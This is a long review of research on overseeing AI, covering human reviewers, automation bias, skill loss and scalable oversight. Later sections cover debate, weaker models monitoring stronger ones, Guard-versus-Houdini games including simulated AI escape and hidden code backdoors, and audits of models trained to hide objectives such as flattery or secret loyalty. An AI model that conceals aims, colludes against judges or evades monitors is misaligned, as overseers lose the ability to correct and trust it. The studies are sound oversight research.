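Narayanan and Kapoor do not share the premise that AI will replace most human work, and expect people to move into supervising AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a related assumption, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, the dependence on human workers would remain.

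The other main premise is that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, which suggests that laws and habits can keep a state democratic. But Norway also needs its citizens' taxes and labour, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed neither.

Both premises can be tested. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP stayed at around 60% for over a century. If it stayed near that level after AI could do most jobs, their claim about replacement would be wrong. If the share collapsed and governments kept responding to ordinary voters for decades, their claim about dependence would be wrong. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. But the decisive evidence would come late, and they think the loss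 of influence could be irreversible by then.

### Human reviewers as cover for flawed systems

Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that take this approach. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, so the criticism applies to case-by-case review, not to every way of controlling AI.

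Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight that these policies require, partly because of automation bias. Green also argues that the policies cause harm. Officials approve systems they would otherwise reject because they expect a person to check them, and they can blame that person when something goes wrong.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but let judges use the tool as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and if the score can change it, the worries about errors and bias remain.

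Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology shifted the blame to the people who used it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but still blamed "sloppy" investigators, who had not chosen to buy it.

Green would replace this reliance on reviewers with institutional oversight. Suppose a welfare agency wants software that flags claims for possible fraud. It would have to do the following:

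1. Show that the software is appropriate. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual judgment the decision requires and whether the software is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
2. Test the software together with its reviewers, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with caseworkers. The agency may go ahead only if the software improves their decisions and they can do the checking expected of them.
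3. Publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.
4. Keep monitoring after approval, for example by comparing how often caseworkers override the software for claimants of different races.

The main change under this scheme is that the agency has to show that reviewers succeed before it may use the system, whereas at present critics have to show that they fail.

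Green's claim that reviewers fail could turn out to be too strong. Green cites an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that better design could help. Trials in working agencies would refute the claim if reviewers regularly corrected bad recommendations and left good ones alone. They would not refute the whole argument, because Green thinks that good reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose. The objection to an accurate system for mass surveillance, for example, is moral. Researchers could test the claim about blame beyond the single case of Detroit by comparing how often vendors and agency heads face consequences with and without a human reviewer.

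Institutional oversight could also give false comfort. A council may approve a report it does not understand, and a laboratory trial provides little evidence about software the vendor has since updated. Monitoring after approval helps with the problem of updates, but not with the council's lack of understanding.

### The oversight paradox

A reviewer who passes Green's trial may not stay good at the job. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", explains why, though its subject was the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which may be the hardest part. An operator who mostly watches loses the skill of running the plant by hand, but has to take over when conditions are unusual and skill matters most. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step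 in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) applies this to office work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none may lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. Giving someone the legal right to intervene doesn't guarantee that they will know when to. The article proposes that rules require people to show that they can override the system, and that employers schedule regular work without it.

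The article illustrates the speed of change with GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts score about 65%, while the best model scored 39% in 2023 and about 94% in 2026. On this test, AI has overtaken its overseers, which is a different problem from overseers losing skill. A scientist who has lost no skill and still scores 65% would struggle to correct a system that scores 94%. Practice without AI might preserve the scientist's skill, but it would not close the gap.

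Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose work is easier to approve and harder to scrutinise. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen.

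The paradox is strongest when checking a task takes the same skill as doing it, as with the lawyer's contract. Some oversight takes different skills. An analyst with statistical training and good records can detect that a bank refuses women more often than equally reliable men, without ever having judged a loan application. Delegation therefore threatens case-by-case review more than it threatens review of overall results. But someone still has to decide whether a suspicious pattern is really a fault, and that may take skill in judging applications.

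A long-term study could test the argument directly by giving the same planted errors to people who had delegated a task for years and to people who had kept doing it by hand. If both groups caught equally many, the argument would be wrong about that task. If the people who delegated needed only a few days of practice each year to keep up, the danger would be real but easier to avoid than the argument implies.

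### The timing problem

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, describes a problem that applies to all these arguments. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

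Acting early can mean restricting the wrong thing. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing officials a way to read private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified but want stronger reasons for it than for action against harm that has already occurred.

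Waiting can make it harder to take work back from AI, because people may no longer have the skills to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it can do the work. For example, a bank might discover after five years that its AI lending system is unfair, when it no longer employs anyone who can judge applications by hand. It would then have to choose between using an unfair system and not lending at all.

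Slow adoption would ease the dilemma by leaving more time between the first signs of harm and the point where change becomes expensive. Resilience also helps, because some precautions are useful whatever the harm turns out to be. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer from attackers, whether or not the attackers use AI. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. For the bank, this could mean paying some officers to keep processing applications by hand in case the system fails, even if that looks wasteful while it works.

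The dilemma describes a tendency, and evidence that regulators often fix widespread technologies easily after harm appears would count against it. There are some examples. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic halts, although automated trading was already common. American officials also began overseeing self-driving cars while few were on the road. But market crashes and car crashes are hard to miss. The dilemma is more severe for harms such as wrongly refused loans, which can accumulate for years without any single event to prompt an investigation.

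## Experiments and workplace studies of people who oversee AI

Green's claim that human reviewers fail is about behaviour, so researchers can test it. They usually show people an AI system's advice, some of which is wrong, and count how often people reject the wrong advice. They also need to count how often people reject correct advice, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error without distinguishing good advice from bad.

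### Reviewing a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to use details such as age, education and income to predict who would do well. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models did not.

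Each professional then chose between two applicants, twelve times. About a third chose without AI help, a third saw the fair AI's grades for each applicant, and a third saw the generic AI's. The professionals earned more if an applicant they picked did more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers warned everyone who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

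The warning made little difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

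The AI still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias. Even an overseer who only occasionally gives in to a biased AI shifts decisions in the same direction each time, so the effect builds up over many applicants.

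In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. They had the power to override the AI in every case, but they lacked two of Sterz and colleagues' other conditions: the knowledge to recognise a bad recommendation and a strong wish to prevent the harm.

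American participants followed a biased AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. The résumés signalled race through names and affinity groups, and the researchers controlled for quality. People who worked without AI, or with a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. People who worked with a severely biased AI chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. In some conditions, the AI's advice influenced even people who thought it was poor.

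The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) reports that bias was 13% lower among participants who began with an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise intended to reveal unconscious bias.

The gap between 55% and 90% may come from how much reason the participants had to disagree with the AI. If two résumés are equally good, a reviewer has no particular reason to disagree. The European professionals had already written down their own preferences, and they saw applicants who differed in up to six ways. Neither experiment tested this explanation. In both, each choice looked reasonable by itself and the discrimination appeared only in the totals, as it would at the bank.

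### Missed errors and needless corrections

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both ways a reviewer can go wrong. They paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

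Participants judged about two thirds of these suggestions correctly, but their success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that broke an accounting rule, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Recognizing that it was right required knowing that companies can measure emissions from electricity in two ways.

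Beck and colleagues also varied the task at random:

- Half the participants could win a small bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. This had no meaningful effect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This did not change how people treated the later ones.
- Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

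Extra work therefore made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, but it did not make them less accurate overall. Attitudes had a clearer effect. Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. But four in seven of the suggestions in this study were wrong, and scepticism would be much less useful with an AI that is nearly always right.

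*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) shows that people can become less accurate by rejecting good advice. Participants did an image task with an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate. When they had reason to care how they came across, they followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often and used their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Each switch lowered their chance of being right by 60 points, so their overall score fell by 2.7 points (4.5% of 60), to 78.2%. An officer who overrides an AI to look independent could also make more mistakes.

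People can also abandon a correct judgment because of an AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants recorded a decision about each medical image and could change it after seeing an AI's output. The AI led them to correct 184 wrong decisions and to change 59 right ones to wrong, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The researchers then rescored the 27 least ambiguous images against the judgment of independent radiologists. On these images, the AI led participants to correct 61 decisions and to make 40 wrong, a gain of only 1.5 points. The original labels had made the AI look more helpful, so studies of whether AI and people improve each other's work need reliable labels.

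### When review helps

A reviewer reduces errors only if they correct more wrong decisions than they introduce. Suppose the bank's AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A loan officer reviews them all and catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 80. The officer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 294 new errors. The bank ends up with 374 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as without review.

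| Hypothetical case | AI errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 200 | 60% | 3% | 374 (80 old, 294 new) |
| Officer catches more errors | 200 | 90% | 3% | 314 (20 old, 294 new) |
| Officer overturns less | 200 | 60% | 0.5% | 129 (80 old, 49 new) |
| Worse AI | 1,000 | 60% | 3% | 670 (400 old, 270 new) |
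| Better AI | 100 | 60% | 3% | 337 (40 old, 297 new) |

Training the officer to catch more errors would not solve the problem. Even an officer who caught all 200 would leave the bank worse off, because of the 294 new mistakes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, c is the share of those errors that the officer catches, and w is the share of correct decisions that the officer overturns. With c at 60% and w at 3%, the AI has to be wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. An officer could therefore help in the first year and do harm in the fifth without changing at all, because the AI has improved.

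In the starting case, the officer removes 120 AI errors and adds 294 new ones, so review is still worthwhile if an average AI error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as an average error by the officer. Review could also be worthwhile if the bank sent the officer only doubtful cases. If it could pick out 1,000 decisions that contained 150 of the 200 AI errors, the officer would catch 90 of them and wrongly overturn about 26 correct decisions, which would reduce total errors to about 136.

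The same arithmetic applies to the experiments. In Beck and colleagues' task, accepting every suggestion would have scored 43%, so reviewers who scored about 67% were a clear improvement. With an AI that was right 98% of the time, they would have made the results much worse unless they became far more reluctant to overturn its suggestions. Researchers plant many errors so that they can measure detection, but this makes review look more useful than it would be where errors are rare.

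### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI. They had done this by hand in 2024, with 370 results that mostly involved older kinds of AI. For the new version, AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and repeat the process as new work appears. By October 2026, the new version included 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI.

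The experiments measured very different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a common unit, Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is the typical spread of scores within the groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. For example, if loan officers without AI judge 70 of 100 applications correctly on average, officers with AI judge 75 correctly, and the spread is 10, then g is about 0.5.

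| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helps people, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. This second comparison is more relevant to oversight because, when the AI is the better of the two, a negative figure means that people made its results worse. The comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

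People and AI together can outperform either alone when each contributes something the other lacks and the people know when to defer. In the 2024 analysis, they tended to do so where people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short where the AI alone was better. In the 2026 analysis, the combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The Joint Research Centre's professionals still discriminated even though they had explanations.

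More than 90% of the variation in results comes from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average result is a poor guide to any particular job. Many of the experiments measured speed or creative quality rather than whether anyone caught the AI's mistakes. Still, they show that adding a person to an AI does not reliably improve on the AI alone.

### Supervising agents

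Someone overseeing an agent has much more to check than one recommendation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a test in two others, and passed every provided test despite a hidden defect in the remaining two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

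Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and a larger share of that time passed without typing. An employer that measured activity by keystrokes would therefore have favored people who missed the defects. In Beck and colleagues' simpler task, however, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy.

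An obvious failure by the agent made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the task immediately after such a failure, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. If the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the result is consistent with the concern that people become less vigilant when an agent is reliable.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people try four strategies for overseeing agents that operate websites for their users. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the problematic actions that did occur. No strategy was best on every measure of users' experience.

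*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits before an agent started, worked out plans with it, and reviewed its results afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. They often gave agents small tasks, so not watching was less risky than it would be with an agent that runs for hours.

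Reviewing code that an agent had written was also hard, because the developers had not thought it through themselves. If they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They coped by using shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
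- They skimmed results and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study show the danger of relying on tests. Judging code by whether it looks right is a problem even for a conscientious reviewer. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, having reviewed every line and thought that the lines "looked legit". The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of code for important systems, while another let the agent work freely on a prototype. Interviews can reveal such habits, but not how many errors got through.

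Passi and Singh (2026) spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, they divide oversight into three practices according to when it happens.

Post-hoc auditing means reconstructing an agent's steps after it has finished. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass. The scientists found the fault only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

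Such audits can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages while answering a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone who wanted to check their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

Real-time monitoring means watching for problems while an agent works. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher used a simple graph of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so if they didn't, the researcher would see at once that something had gone wrong. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks normal.

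Steering means shaping the work before it starts, for example by restricting which files an agent can open, requiring approval for certain actions, or breaking a task into smaller steps. It can rule out some failures, but only those the user anticipates.

Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build and deploy agents must share responsibility for oversight rather than leave it to users. Their cases support part of this, since a user can't audit records that the builder didn't keep. But the cases come from scientists whose job was to test agents, so they had time to look for faults. A researcher who only wanted the result might have accepted the single fly. Samir Passi also co-wrote the study of developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

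### Loss of skill

Many of these failures came from people who did not know enough to recognise a mistake. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that overseers need skill at the task itself. If people lose that skill by using AI, they also become worse at overseeing it, as the oversight paradox predicts.

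The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI to point out such growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

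This was an observational study, so the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time, and either could explain some of the drop. The study also covers only a few months, so it can't show whether the decline would continue or whether practice would reverse it. It does show that trained doctors' unaided performance fell soon after AI was introduced.

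The design of the AI may affect how much skill people lose. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes an experiment with 78 professional data annotators in three equal groups. One group worked without AI, one reviewed suggestions from a "restrained" AI, which flagged an item only when it was fairly sure, and one reviewed suggestions from a "zealous" AI, which flagged anything that might be relevant. The zealous AI helped people work faster and miss less. When the researchers later removed the AI, those who had trained with the restrained AI did worse. An overseer who sees only confident suggestions may get less practice at searching for what the AI missed.

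### Changes that improved oversight

Feedback is one of the more promising remedies. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got the feedback, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The Joint Research Centre's professionals had also asked for feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It also recommends clear guidance on overriding an AI and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The experiment did not test any of these. A bank could give feedback on outcomes only for the loans it approved.

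Better displays have so far been disappointing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of presenting an agent's work, which helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The added confidence could even be harmful if it leads overseers to stop looking for errors sooner.

Changing the overseer's job may matter as much as changing the interface. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clearer idea of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, a chance to contribute something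 of their own, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve recommendations for designers, but did not test whether following them would help people catch more errors.

Most of these experiments took place under conditions unlike an overseer's job. Wrong answers had no serious consequences, and the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment was worth 75 pence. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they could also make them more deferential, because a loan officer who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the AI, while overriding a correct one is a visible personal mistake. Participants also knew they were in a study, and many encountered several errors within an hour, whereas a loan officer may have to stay alert for weeks before the AI makes a single serious mistake.

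## Experiments in using AI and technical tools to oversee AI

An overseer who checks an agent's work unaided has more to read than anyone can, and some of it may be too hard to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran AI research agents for about $4 an hour and paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices, one hour of expert review costs as much as about 37 hours of agent work. The expert may also be less able than the agent. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had 20 AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for set problems in AI research. The best model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, although the confidence interval was wide (1.15 to 4.37).

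Scalable oversight means methods that let overseers, human or AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods use AI for part of the checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on the alternative of scaling up human review to match the volume of AI output.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge an answer that the judge could not have worked out alone. In the version that Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested, it works like this:

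1. Researchers choose a question with a known answer and tell two AI debaters to defend opposite sides.
2. The debaters argue for three rounds. Each can read everything the other has said.
3. Another AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and picks a side. It cannot see the source text that the debaters are arguing about.
4. The researchers compare the judge's choice with the known answer.

The hope is that an opponent will point out the flaw in a false argument. At the bank, one AI could defend the decision to refuse the nurse's loan while another argued against it. The second would have reason to mention the misread payslip, and the loan officer could then compare two numbers instead of rereading the whole file.

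Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Consultancy is closer than debate to how people normally use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets of experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with an adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Most real advisers are right more than half the time, so these experiments do not show how much debate would help in ordinary use.

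The same paper proposes that people with only one adviser accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If each check missed 20% of false claims and the checks were independent, three checks together would miss 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but they would miss more if they tended to miss the same claims.

Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions in a debate may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

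### A weaker model as a guard

People can also have a weaker AI model watch a stronger one. They might trust the weaker model more because it has a longer record or is less capable of causing harm. Suppose the bank's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a loan officer has time to check 200:

1. The agent records each action it wants to take.
2. The trusted model reads the record and scores how suspicious each action looks.
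3. The bank's software holds back the 200 actions with the highest scores.
4. The officer approves, corrects or blocks each of these. If several share a fault, the bank restricts what the agent may do.

If 20 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, an officer who checked 200 at random would see one about every two or three days. If the trusted model ranked 15 of the 20 among the 200 most suspicious, an officer who checked those instead would see 15 a day. The officer would still have to recognise them, and the arrangement fails if the weaker model cannot detect when the stronger one does something wrong.

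### How success changes with the gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly that ability declines as the gap between the models grows. In their games, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They played models against each other in both roles and used the results to give each model two ratings per game, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

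p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. For example, if the Guard has a rating of 1,000 and the Houdini 1,200, the exponent is 0.5. Ten to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16, so the Guard wins 1 / 4.16, or 24%, of games. It wins half of them if the ratings are equal and 9% if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. General ability helps more in some games than in others. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini have equal ratings in a game, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If this adds 400 points to its game rating, the Guard's chance of winning falls from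 50% to 9%. If it adds 200 points, the chance falls to 24%, and if it adds none, the chance stays at 50%.

Skill can also reach a ceiling. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a perfect Guard would not lose to a far more intelligent opponent. Oversight should therefore be easier to sustain for tasks where skill at checking has a ceiling that the overseer can reach.

| Game | The Guard's task | Which role gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
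| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the secret enemy among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guard | 9.4% |

The Debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. This held for three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side improved much. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped the Houdini more than the overseer. Stronger Houdinis did better because more of their hidden flaws worked, though the flaws that worked were no harder to find.

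Engels and colleagues estimated the percentages in the table from lines they fitted to the ratings. The estimates assume "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both models have the same general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points more capable then has a 50% chance of success if done in one step. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead each time and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Four steps would lower this to 52%, because there are more chances to fail. If the game favoured neither side, splitting the gap would reduce the chance of success from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

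Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to repeat the whole process. Suppose developers release a new generation of AI every six months, and each release carries a 10% chance of irreversible failure. The chance that people are still in control would fall to one half after about three years and four months. With a 1% chance of failure, this would take about 34 years. A method that works nine times out of ten could therefore be inadequate for preventing irreversible failures, even if it is useful for ordinary errors.

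The games simplify real oversight. The researchers instructed the models to act as adversaries, the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and Chatbot Arena votes may partly reflect which answers people like. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

An earlier study by Kenton and colleagues gives the general pattern some support. *The Oversight Game* (2025) says the study found that weak judges can oversee stronger models until the gap becomes too large. Later work seems to have introduced new methods more often than it has retested the estimates. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, offers a method with formal guarantees for agents that take many actions in sequence. It is therefore unclear whether the percentages apply to models from late 2026.

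### Searching a model for hidden aims

A model may behave well in every case an overseer checks and still have an aim that its developer did not intend. An alignment audit looks for such aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find one. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated scoring system used to train models, and trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Their techniques included testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and analysing its training data.

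Several teams found the hidden objective, but their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. An auditor who can only question a finished model may therefore miss something that its developer could find. One model and a handful of teams are too few to show how often this would happen.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

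The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped less, and one that tried to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use, because it used the tool too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not work out what it meant.

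Different tools also helped the investigator find different behaviours. When it received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. An auditor using several methods might therefore find more than any one method's average score suggests.

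The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When a model had learned it from documents describing it, more than 80% of runs with the best tool succeeded. When the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, the tools helped only modestly, and that benefit largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of secrecy training. Unintended behaviour in a commercial model may not resemble either case. Counting a run as a success if any of ten guesses was right is also generous, since a real auditor would have to investigate all ten to find out which, if any, was correct.

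### Audit agents for researchers

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI auditor could help people check an AI agent's work on a long task. Their system does scientific research over many rounds and saves a structured record of each step. A separate audit agent can search this record, answer a scientist's questions and rerun analyses.

The researchers inserted errors into a paper about one of the system's projects and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four had only the paper and the code, and the other four also had the research record and the audit agent.

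| | Paper and code | With the record and audit agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported by the whole group | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different planted errors found per person, on average | 0.25 | 3.5 |

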